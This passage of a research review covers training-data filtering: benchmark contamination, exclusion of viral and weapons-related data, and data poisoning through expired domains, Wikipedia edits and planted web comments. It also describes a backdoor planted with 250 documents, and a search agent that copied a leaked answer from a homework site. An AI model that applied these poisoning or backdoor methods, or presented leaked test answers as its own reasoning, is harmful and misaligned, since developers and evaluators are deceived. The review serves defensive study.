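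Han and colleagues also tried a date filter that admitted only pages from before the benchmark's release. Scores fell, but stayed well above those without search. They may have fallen because the filter removed copies posted after the release, or because it removed other useful pages published since. The filter was also incomplete, because it relied on recorded dates and could let through undated pages.

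The 3% figure depends on the search tool as well as on what is online. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

### Exam sites and original articles

In a June 2026 follow-up, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues looked for leaks on any website. They ran Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research agent on six medical benchmarks and had a language model judge whether the pages the agent visited revealed the answer. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions, the agent found the answer alongside the question in 24% of cases. Medical exam questions are widely available on exam-preparation sites, question banks and forums. In one case from another benchmark, the agent found the answer on the homework site Chegg and abandoned its own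 reasoning.

Web addresses poorly predicted these leaks. For three-quarters of the MedMCQA questions, the search results included a suspicious address, such as a dataset host's or an exam site's. Only a third of those questions led to a page that revealed the answer. In four benchmarks, the agent did better on questions with suspicious addresses, but in the other two it did worse.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination raised scores by up to 4%. That figure appears to come from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on all of them and 20.8% on those where no suspicious address came up. But the judge found a revealed answer for only three of the 149, which could explain at most 2 points of the difference. The questions with suspicious addresses may have been easier for the agent.

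Frequent leaks don't always change a score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on the American medical licensing exam. It scored 99% with search and 97% without.

A list of trusted sources worked well on one benchmark and badly on another. The agent from the company Valyu seems to search curated sources such as PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. It had no leaks on the same 100 MedQA questions, but a 78% leakage rate on PubMedQA. The trusted sources excluded the exam sites but included the PubMed articles that PubMedQA's questions come from.

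### Exact copies in Olmo 3's training data

If a developer publishes its training data, researchers can search it directly for test questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) did this for Olmo 3 in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched 1% of the data from the model's main training stages and all of the post-training data used to turn it into an assistant.

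One of the post-training datasets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles. Among puzzles with grids of four by four or larger, the share was at least 70%. The Olmo team had used this dataset for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives a reward for correct answers. The team has since fixed the error.

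It is unclear how the copies got in. N-gram overlap should catch puzzles copied word for word, so most likely nobody had checked this dataset against this benchmark. A content filter can only find test questions that the developer gives it to look for.

The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies were the likely cause. The score had risen more in the previous stage, from 18% to 28.4%, and they found no copies in that stage's data. The copies therefore explain only part of the model's progress on these puzzles.

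### The same problem in other words

The researchers also looked for semantic duplicates, training items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They defined these broadly, counting any item if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, even if it poses a more general problem.

To find possible duplicates, they converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looked for the training items closest to each test item. This took about two days on eight GPUs. A language model then judged whether each candidate was a duplicate, and a stronger model rechecked the ones the first had accepted.

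A search of the Olmo data found at least one duplicate for 75.9% of the problems in a set from the programming contest site CodeForces, and for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Its duplicate was a function that did the same thing with a different method and different variable names.

The MBPP result is convincing, since about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training items were true duplicates. It is also unsurprising, because a large collection of code is bound to include such basic exercises.

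The CodeForces figure is less certain because the researchers counted a problem as duplicated if the judge accepted any of 100 candidates. If the judge had wrongly and independently accepted just 1.4% of candidates, it would have found a "duplicate" for 76% of problems even if none existed. In a manual check, the first model wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates, though the second model should have removed many of these errors. The judge also missed some real duplicates, which is why Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds. A safer estimate for CodeForces is 28.4%, the share of problems whose single closest match was a duplicate.

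They then tested whether published decontamination methods would have removed the pairs they had found.

| Method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's 13-gram overlap | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

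No single method removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. The Olmo team had already decontaminated part of this data, which may have removed some of the easier matches. These methods would probably do better on unfiltered data, but they detect shared wording, and most of these duplicates have little of it.

### How much duplicates raise scores

The effect on scores varied greatly between benchmarks. In one experiment, the researchers took 250 murder mysteries from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of them. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, both on the mysteries that had been reworded and on the other half. Training on texts that resembled the mysteries but weren't duplicates made little difference.

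Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one combination of changes lowered the score by almost 9 points. Training on reworded MBPP exercises raised accuracy on the unseen half by 7 points, but it also raised the score on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%, so the model may have learned something useful about programming.

In a further experiment with a more realistic number of duplicates, the researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with reworded versions of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each. They trained Olmo 3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models on this mixture for ten passes. On the 125 held-out mysteries, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than the same models trained only on the ordinary examples.

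The researchers estimate that duplicates of any given MBPP exercise occur at a rate of four in 10,000 in the Olmo data. That rate is probably too high for most benchmarks, because few have problems this common. They found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Duplicating 125 mysteries at once also meant that 5% of the training examples were murder mysteries from one benchmark. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained on ordinary examples fell from 57.4% to 51.0% on the held-out mysteries between the fifth and tenth passes.

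Still, the result matters to benchmark creators who publish some questions and keep the rest secret. Training on reworded versions of the public questions could raise scores on the secret ones, even if nobody has leaked them.

### What developers do now

Many developers still look for benchmark questions in training data by checking for shared wording. The *K2-Horizon* team scanned its training data for runs of eight tokens from benchmark questions. Its software extended each match as far as it could, then scored the overlap, giving rare phrases more weight than common ones. The team removed documents that scored at least 0.85 for any of the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results. It had removed 88,625 documents at the time of the report, and most of the matches were nearly exact copies.

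*K2-Horizon* says that the scan can't find paraphrased or translated questions. This is a serious gap because the team used about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, and about three-quarters of the tokens it took from two public web datasets were rephrasings, translations or generated questions and answers. The scan found no match for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but reworded versions could still be in the data.

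*FLUX* reports scanning about 62 million documents with the same tool and removing 243. It describes the rest, less cautiously, as "contamination-free", but the scan supports that description only for close copies.

Dropping whole datasets is usually a bad remedy. In 35 of the 37 datasets where the K2-Horizon team found any match, at most 0.01% of documents matched, so dropping one of these would remove roughly 10,000 or more unmatched documents for each match. But *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on a Swiss open model, reports that one multilingual dataset lost 17.4% of its examples to decontamination, while 15 others lost at most 1.4%. Dropping the multilingual dataset would have removed fewer than five unmatched examples for each match.

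Some developers now also search by meaning. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a check for exact copies followed by an embedding search for paraphrases. For Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA used n-gram overlap and embeddings to find candidate pairs, then had a language model assess each one. The model could label a pair as a copy, a paraphrase, a leak of the answer or method, or merely similar in style. NVIDIA removed data only when the contamination was severe.

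To test the judge, NVIDIA created more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from two benchmarks, including paraphrases and translations, and mixed them with unrelated questions from the same fields. The judge caught 87.5% of the altered questions from one benchmark and 79.1% from the other, with one false alarm. Real duplicates may be harder to recognise than these deliberate alterations.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that the full check removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the post-training data. These samples matched 6% of the questions in 30 benchmarks. Spiesberger and colleagues found far higher rates for Olmo 3, but the figures aren't directly comparable. NVIDIA checked different benchmarks and removed only severe cases, while the Olmo study counted any item that taught the same task.

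Removing every duplicate under that broader definition would make little sense for a benchmark like MBPP. A coding model needs to learn how to flatten a list, and deleting all such examples would make it worse at the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest changing testing as well as filtering. Benchmark creators can keep adding new questions, and testers can report results on a second benchmark for the same skill. If a model improves on only one of the two, it may have learned that test's problems more than the skill itself.

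## Does removing suspect sources remove dangerous knowledge?

A developer removing a benchmark question knows what text to search for. Dangerous knowledge is harder to remove because it is scattered across many texts. A model could learn what makes a pathogen spread from thousands of papers, textbooks and gene sequences, nearly all of which scientists published for good reasons.

The clearest examples of filtering by source come from biology. Some AI models train on DNA or protein sequences and learn to predict the next or missing letter. Biologists use them to study mutations and design proteins, but someone might use them to design a more dangerous virus. Sequence databases usually record the species each entry came from, so a developer can use these labels to leave out suspect organisms.

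### Leaving out the viruses

Evo 2 is a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, and its partners. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. They left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei, such as humans, other animals, plants and fungi) but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria.

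The Evo 2 team gives three pieces of evidence that excluding eukaryotic viruses from the training data worked. The model was poor at predicting the sequences of these viruses. Its scores for mutations in human virus proteins did not correlate with the effects measured in the lab. And when the team tried to make it produce such proteins, the output was "effectively random". But there was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so these tests can't show how much of the weakness came from the exclusion.

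According to the model card for ESM3-open, a protein model, its developer EvolutionaryScale removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The company used labels to identify an initial set of sequences, then compared these with the rest of the training data and removed close matches, which makes this partly a content filter.

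For viral proteins, the rank correlation between predictions about mutations and laboratory measurements was 0.28 for a matching model trained on unfiltered data and 0.17 for ESM3-open. For other proteins, the correlation barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.45. A simple rule that uses no information about the protein's family would also score about 0.17 on the viral proteins.

Few developers do anything similar. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found documented safeguards of any kind for only 3.2% of the models it examined.

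### What a species label misses

A species label identifies the organism a sample came from, but not what that organism's DNA contains or what a given sequence does.

Host genomes contain a lot of viral sequence, which databases list under the host's name. A retrovirus inserts its genes into the DNA of the cell it infects, and if that cell is a sperm or an egg, the host's descendants can inherit them. Remnants of such infections make up about 8% of the human genome, according to *Retroviruses and Cancer*. Other kinds of virus have also left sequences in the genomes of animals, plants and fungi, as *Co-option of a non-retroviral endogenous viral element in planthoppers* explains.

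Evo 2 trained on 15,032 eukaryotic genomes. The cleaning steps that Brixi and colleagues list deal with near-duplicates and poor-quality stretches, but not viral inserts. Leaving the inserts in may be less dangerous than it seems, because mutations have disabled many of the old viruses. Deleting them would also damage a model meant to interpret human DNA.

Retroviruses have acquired many genes from their hosts, and hosts now use some retroviral genes. Similar sequences can therefore have different labels, so removing the ones labeled viral leaves similar host sequences in the data.

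Some samples have no single species to record. A litre of seawater contains DNA from many organisms, and about 854 billion letters of Evo 2's data came from mixed samples. *Environmental Viral Genomes Shed New Light on Virus-Host Interactions in the Ocean* compared 1,847 viral genomes, mostly from ocean samples, with known viruses and found that 36 of them, about 2%, most resembled viruses of eukaryotes. Many marine eukaryotes are single-celled, so these 36 viruses were not necessarily close to any human virus. The researchers could recognise them only by examining their sequences.

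Labels can also be missing. *Evolution shapes and conserves genomic signatures in viruses* reports that a public database had host entries for 2,519 of 2,768 eukaryotic viruses. A filter that used only this database would have no host for the other 9%, though a cautious developer could drop all of those viruses. The 9% does not include viruses whose entries may be wrong or may leave out another species they infect.

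### Broad and narrow exclusions

Developers also have to decide how broad the label should be. Excluding all viruses removes many that are harmless to people, but excluding only a short list of notorious pathogens leaves their relatives in the data.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested four exclusions of different breadth. They trained versions of the protein model ESM-2, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on the full data and on data with these sets removed:

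- proteins from viruses that infect humans;
- proteins from viruses that infect any eukaryote;
- proteins from all viruses;
- proteins from all viruses, plus non-viral proteins that closely resemble them.

The exclusions mattered more in larger models. The table shows how much the models' predictions about mutations improved from the smallest size to the largest, measured by rank correlation with laboratory results.

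| Training data | Improvement on viral proteins | Improvement on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| All viral proteins removed | 0.071 | 0.231 |

The filtered models gained 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. For models below 650 million parameters, the exclusion had no clear effect on this test, mainly because the small unfiltered models also did poorly on it. An experiment on a small model could therefore lead a developer to underestimate how much an exclusion would affect a large one.

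Most of the average loss came from one virus family, the retroviruses, while scores for some other families hardly changed. A developer therefore can't assume that removing everything labelled "virus" weakens a model equally for every virus.

Retroviral scores fell sharply even though the rule left sequences labelled as host in the data, which suggests that the viral remnants in host genomes are a poor substitute for the viruses themselves. However, a DNA model such as Evo 2 is trained on whole genomes, which contain many more of these remnants than a protein database does.

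Exclusion is not a complete or permanent safeguard. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that later tests still found relevant signal in Evo 2. Maiwald and colleagues found that the losses in their own models were reversible.

### Grading pathogen data by risk

Some researchers would replace the broad species label with a grade for how dangerous the data could be. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, proposes that governments and research funders restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data and regularly reassess the restrictions. Almost all other biological data would stay open.

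*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. It cites more than 100 researchers who endorsed data controls in general, but not these five levels, at a conference for the 50th anniversary of Asilomar, the 1975 meeting on the risks of genetic engineering. *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Jassi Pannu, who helped write the proposal, estimates that it would restrict about 1% of biological data. The main concern is new data that link a pathogen's genes to how it behaves, such as how easily it spreads.

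A grade is still metadata, and a developer could filter by it without examining the sequences. But it would be a better proxy than the species name, because somebody would have assessed what the data could be used for, so two datasets on the same virus could have different grades.

That assessment has to happen early to be useful, when people know least. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post that is generally favourable to the scheme, discusses how it would have worked at the start of the pandemic. Data on a new virus might well deserve a high grade just when vaccine developers need it most. A workable scheme would need a fast way to approve users or lower the grade.

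A memo from EBRC (2026), an American consortium for engineering biology, proposes similar tiers of access for the US government's biological data. It points out that individually low-risk records may, when combined, reveal characteristics of a pathogen that no single database does. Training an AI model combines records, so a developer who used only data graded low-risk could still end up with a dangerous combination.

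### Why not drop the virology journals?

Text has no species label, but a developer could filter it by journal or subject category. Excluding every virology journal would be simple and would surely remove some dangerous details.

Removing virology journals would also remove research on vaccines, diagnostic tests and the tracking of outbreaks. A virology journal is a mixed source, like a news site with a few hateful articles. Most of its papers are useful to doctors and of little use to a terrorist, and a worrying paper may have only one worrying paragraph.

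The same facts would also remain in other sources, such as textbooks, theses, patents, general science journals and news reports. The vocabulary, at least, is widespread. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, 8.42% of the documents in a general web dataset contained two or more terms from a list drawn from biology papers relevant to biological threats. Many of these documents were probably harmless, but a developer who had removed the journals would still have to consider them.

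### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered documents by their text and ignored their source. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could be misused, and software searched the training data for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stayed in without further review. The others could go to a classifier trained partly on examples labelled by experts. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

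The classifier made the filter much less wasteful. In the data for the last stage of training, the word list flagged 9.36% of documents, but the classifier cleared almost half of those, so the researchers removed only 4.96% of the stage's documents. In the data for the main stage, they erred on the side of removing too much and dropped everything that the word list flagged.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data and compared them on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Its questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so the researchers made two stricter versions. One left out questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. In the other, the model had to rate each answer without seeing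 the alternatives.

The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each answer separately. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models whose knowledge the researchers had suppressed after training. Tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading showed no apparent loss outside biology. The filtered models were also more than ten times as resistant to retraining as the models with safeguards added after training.

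This is good evidence that filtering can keep knowledge of a subject out of a model without harming unrelated abilities. It is weaker evidence about weapons, because a multiple-choice test of related facts doesn't measure whether a model could help someone with the practical work.

The filtered models could still use facts supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. A model that can search the web could therefore find and use much of what the filter had removed. The researchers note that a person with the same search tool could look up those facts without the model, so the model might add little.

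This limit can even be useful to a developer that runs its model as an online service. The developer could train the model without the sensitive material, then connect it to a database of that material only for trusted researchers.

### Anthropic's filter

Anthropic tried a similar approach with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to score every document in the training data and removed those that scored above a threshold. They then trained a new model on the remaining documents, adding others so that the filtered and unfiltered datasets were the same size.

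On weapons-related questions from WMDP, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, because it counts only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would give:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

The drop is much larger than the stated error of 0.4 points on each score. But two-thirds of the knowledge the test could detect remained, and the unfiltered model had shown little of it to begin with. Scores did not drop significantly on general knowledge, code, prose, mathematics, or harmless questions about chemistry and biology.

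Chen and colleagues could make the filter stricter by lowering its threshold. Lowering it too far did the most harm in chemistry and biology, which a ban on journals or subject categories would also harm.

They also compared six ways of detecting harmful documents, from matching names on a list to asking a large language model. The large model did best on artificial test documents, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.96, compared with 0.94 for a much smaller model trained for the task. Yet when they used the large model to double-check the small one's choices, the filter no longer worked, and the score on weapons questions rose slightly. They suspect that real training documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

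The filter in *Deep Ignorance* brought scores on one test down to chance, but that doesn't show it was better than Chen and colleagues' filter, because the two teams used different models, data and versions of the test. O'Brien's team was also willing to discard more than 8% of its main dataset, while Chen and colleagues don't report how much they removed.

### Removing words instead of documents

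Both of these filters keep or drop whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens, so they could cut one sentence from a page and keep the rest.

A model can learn from a few words in a document. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, some of which contained short French quotations, and the model picked up some basic French. A filter that sorted whole documents by language would have had to delete many useful English pages to prevent this.

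Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they trained were too small to have dangerous abilities. They wanted to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, which is closely related. A classifier marked the medical tokens. In one version of the filter, the model still read these tokens as context but wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced them.

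To compare token filters with document filters, researchers trained a series of models with 521 million parameters, each with between 3% and 50% of its training tokens removed. Whenever the two kinds of filter did equal damage to a model's grasp of medical text, the token filter did less damage to its grasp of biology.

The gap between token filtering and document filtering was much larger in Rathi and Radford's biggest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, the model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. After document filtering, it did as well as one trained with about one-thirtieth. The filters may not have been equally strict, since Rathi and Radford set each to its own best balance of precision and recall. Still, both became more effective as the models grew, as Maiwald and colleagues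 also found for proteins.

A document, like a website, can therefore contain both dangerous and harmless text. Filtering by document instead of by site removes less harmless text, and filtering by token removes even less, provided that the classifier can still classify the smaller units accurately.

Medical vocabulary is relatively easy to mark word by word. But a dangerous method may consist of ordinary laboratory steps that are each harmless alone. EBRC's warning about combining low-risk records would then apply to sentences too, and no passage would obviously need deleting, however finely the developer divided the text.

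## Does a trusted website vouch for everything on it?

Developers use source metadata to decide which sites to trust as well as which to avoid. The K2-Horizon team, for example, prefers Wikipedia's copy of a duplicated text to one from a general web crawl. A site's reputation comes from what people have seen on it, but its web address can later pass to a new owner, and people other than the owner may be able to write on its pages. An attacker could use either route to place harmful material on a trusted site.

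### Web addresses that change hands

A website's owner rents its domain. If the owner stops paying, someone else can register the domain and decide what every old link to it returns. This is a particular problem for datasets that consist of links, such as LAION-5B, because developers may download the images years after somebody selected them.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how many images in such datasets were on expired domains. The table shows some of the results.

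| Dataset | Release | Images on expired domains |
|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% |
| LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B | 2022 | 0.29% |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 0.09% |

Older datasets tend to have a larger share of content on expired domains because more owners have had time to let their domains lapse. But even a new dataset can have some. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, someone with $1,000 could already have bought control of about 0.1% of its images.

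The researchers bought a few expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests they received. In six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have tampered with. They answered each request with an error message instead of an image.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" tested the possible effect of poisoning by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a separate copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on this copy misclassified the targeted image 60% of the time.

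Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had done this in practice. They looked for sites where both the images and the owner had changed since the dataset's release. In Conceptual Captions, the only suspicious case was a site whose new owner was showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M either, though that search covered only the period up to August 2022.

### Keeping a hash of each file

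As a remedy, the researchers propose storing a hash of each file when the dataset is made. Anyone who later downloads the file computes its hash again and discards the file if the two hashes differ. The developer no longer has to trust the address, because the hash identifies the exact file originally selected. Hashes have since been published for six of the datasets.

A hash can't show that the original file was good, and it protects only against changes made after someone computed it. LAION, for example, computed its hashes after releasing LAION-5B, so if a domain's new owner had already replaced an image, the hash would match the replacement.

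The main drawback is that sites often change files for innocent reasons, such as resizing an image or saving it in another format. Of the 3.3 million original images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the images still online, and almost all of those were probably harmless.

Perceptual hashes would accept most of the resized images but are less secure, because an attacker can make a harmful image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

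The text on a page can also change, and failed downloads can make such changes look more common than they are. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) rechecked web pages that AI systems had cited in 2023. Among pages that had supported the cited claim, 21.9% seemed to have changed without any error message. Excluding responses that the server marked as successful but that contained no usable page lowered the figure to 5.8%. A developer who treated every mismatch as tampering would mostly be flagging failed downloads.

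Another solution is to store the files themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes an image dataset that does this, so changes on the original site don't affect it. Its developers could do so because the images are in the public domain. Most web-scale image datasets contain copyrighted or private images, and storing them all would also be expensive.

### Old reputations and new crawls

Common Crawl stores the text of each page, so a site's new owner can't alter the copies already in the archive. But a developer may apply an old rating to a new crawl. If an expert rated a medical site as reliable in 2022 and someone else bought the domain in 2024, a list of trusted sites could admit the new owner's pages in 2026.

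Hashes don't solve this problem, because nobody has judged the new pages, so there is no approved version to compare them with. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from American and allied security agencies, makes this point about crawled web data in general. It calls judgements about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient" and suggests, for example, accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites.

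That would make an attack harder, but it would also exclude a lot of good material that appears only once. It assumes that the sites are independent, but many sites copy from one another. The agencies advise organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use it until there is a better way to establish trust.

Search engines face the same problem. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced a rule against buying an expired domain to exploit its reputation, and gave the example of a former medical site filled with casino pages. Another new rule covered pages that outsiders publish on a trusted site, with little oversight from the site, to benefit from its search ranking.

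Google also said that its main ranking systems mostly assess individual pages, although they use some information about the whole site. On 30 August 2026, Google stopped applying manual spam demotions for users in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*.

### Text the site's owner didn't write

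Even if a domain never changes hands, its owner may not have written everything on it. Some of the hateful text in Dolma, for example, came from readers' comments on ordinary sites.

Wikipedia is the best-known site that outsiders can edit. Its volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which can preserve bad edits that volunteers later remove. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past editing records that an attacker could get malicious edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits, and they expected bans and limits on rapid editing to keep the real share lower.

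The researchers proposed holding each snapshot back while trusted editors correct it. They estimated that extending the review time from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

Most of the web has no comparable group of editors. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues examined comment sections across the web to find out how often a planted comment would end up in training data.

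They scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them. In stored copies of these pages, they replaced existing comments with short planted questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words. They then processed the pages with the tools used for Dolma 3. The planted text survived extraction in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters:

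0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13% of crawled pages

The filters included a URL blocklist, which does little against a comment on a site that nobody has reason to block. The content filters scored each page as a whole, so a short comment on a long article makes little difference. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%.

Outsiders also write advertisements, but these proved much less risky. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages. A visitor's browser normally loads the advertisement separately, so the stored page contains only an empty space for it.

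### How large is 0.13%?

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. This comparison is a little misleading, because 0.13% is a share of crawled pages and 0.067% is a share of the documents left after filtering. If pages with comments pass the filters about as often as other pages, the planted comments could be in roughly 2.4% of the remaining documents (3.4% × 71.9%).

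However, both 0.13% and 2.4% apply only if the attacker posts on every page that has comments. In a separate count by the same team, only 84,429 of 372,883 such pages, or 23%, accepted comments without an account. Counting only those would reduce the 0.13% to about 0.03%.

The true figure could be lower still. The researchers posted nothing on real websites, so they didn't test whether spam filters would block the comments, moderators would delete them, or Common Crawl would revisit the pages while the comments were still up. They also used only one set of filters, and the large AI companies may crawl and filter the web differently.

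The simulation is good evidence that ordinary filters can miss planted comments, but much weaker evidence about how many comments an attacker could get into a dataset.

### Why a few hundred documents matter

A small share of the training data can be enough to change a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Their trigger made the model produce gibberish.

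In one study, researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger ones proportionately more data. At every model size, 250 planted documents were enough for the attack to work, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to attack.

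This is a problem for source filters, because a blocklist that removed 99% of 25,000 planted documents would still leave 250. In the final mix for Olmo 3, that would be one in every 12.6 million web documents, too few to find with a random sample of practical size.

The result may not hold for every kind of harm. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines how planted data makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. That harm depends on the share of planted data, the model's size, and how far its training has progressed.

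The 250-document result also doesn't apply directly to comments. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, far longer than the comments in the simulation, and Souly and colleagues put them straight into the training data without filtering. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a different backdoor.

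### What planted comments did to models

Graf and colleagues tested this later stage with a different kind of planted text. They wrote short questions and answers that favoured one company, such as a carmaker, over a rival, and mixed them into the training data for models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

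A model with no preference would score about 50%. The largest model scored 52.5% when trained on clean data and 63.7% when planted text made up 0.001% of its training tokens. It scored 71.2% at ten times that rate and 71.5% at a hundred times that rate.

Most of the effect disappeared after instruction tuning, in which the researchers trained the models on examples of helpful and safe answers. The table shows how much planted text, at 0.1% of the training tokens, raised the score above that of a clean model of the same size.

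| Parameters | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the largest about 14%. With only 20 test comparisons for each pair of companies, the differences of one to three points in the larger models may be noise. The decline with model size is reassuring, but the largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the trend may not continue in commercial models. The test measured probabilities, not whether the model would recommend the promoted company to a user.

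Many developers now rewrite training text to improve its quality, but this only partly protects against planted text. When Graf and colleagues had a language model rephrase pages with planted text, gibberish survived in only 1.2% of them, while claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

### Separating comments from articles

Graf and colleagues suggest that developers treat comments as a separate source from the article above them. Developers could remove the comments during extraction or filter them more strictly than the article.

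Developers could also compare copies of a page from different crawls and look more closely at comments added since the earlier copy. Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how quickly people can post and moderating what they write.

Removing all comments would be simpler, but the model would lose some useful text. On a programming forum, for example, the answers are often more valuable than the question, and outsiders write nearly all of both. A developer who wants to keep these discussions has to judge the posts themselves, since the site's reputation is weak evidence about a new contributor.

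## Do classifiers that read the text escape the problem?

A developer who can't rely on the source can have a classifier judge each text instead. But a classifier learns from labelled examples, and paying people to label hundreds of thousands of texts is expensive. Developers often avoid this expense by labelling everything from one source as good and everything from another as bad or ordinary. The finished classifier is a content filter, since it reads only the text, but it has learned to tell the two sources apart.

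Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of documents from a source it considers good and from the ordinary web. Let g(x) be how common a kind of text x is in the good source, and w(x) how common it is on the web. The best possible classifier would give x this score:

score = g(x) ÷ (g(x) + w(x))

The score rises with g(x) ÷ w(x), so the filter keeps the kinds of text that are most over-represented in the good source compared with the web. If that source were a random sample of the good pages on the web, this ratio would be proportional to the chance that a page is good, and the shortcut would do no harm. But real sources aren't random samples, and if the good source contained no poetry, even an excellent poem would score zero.

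### DCLM's quality classifier

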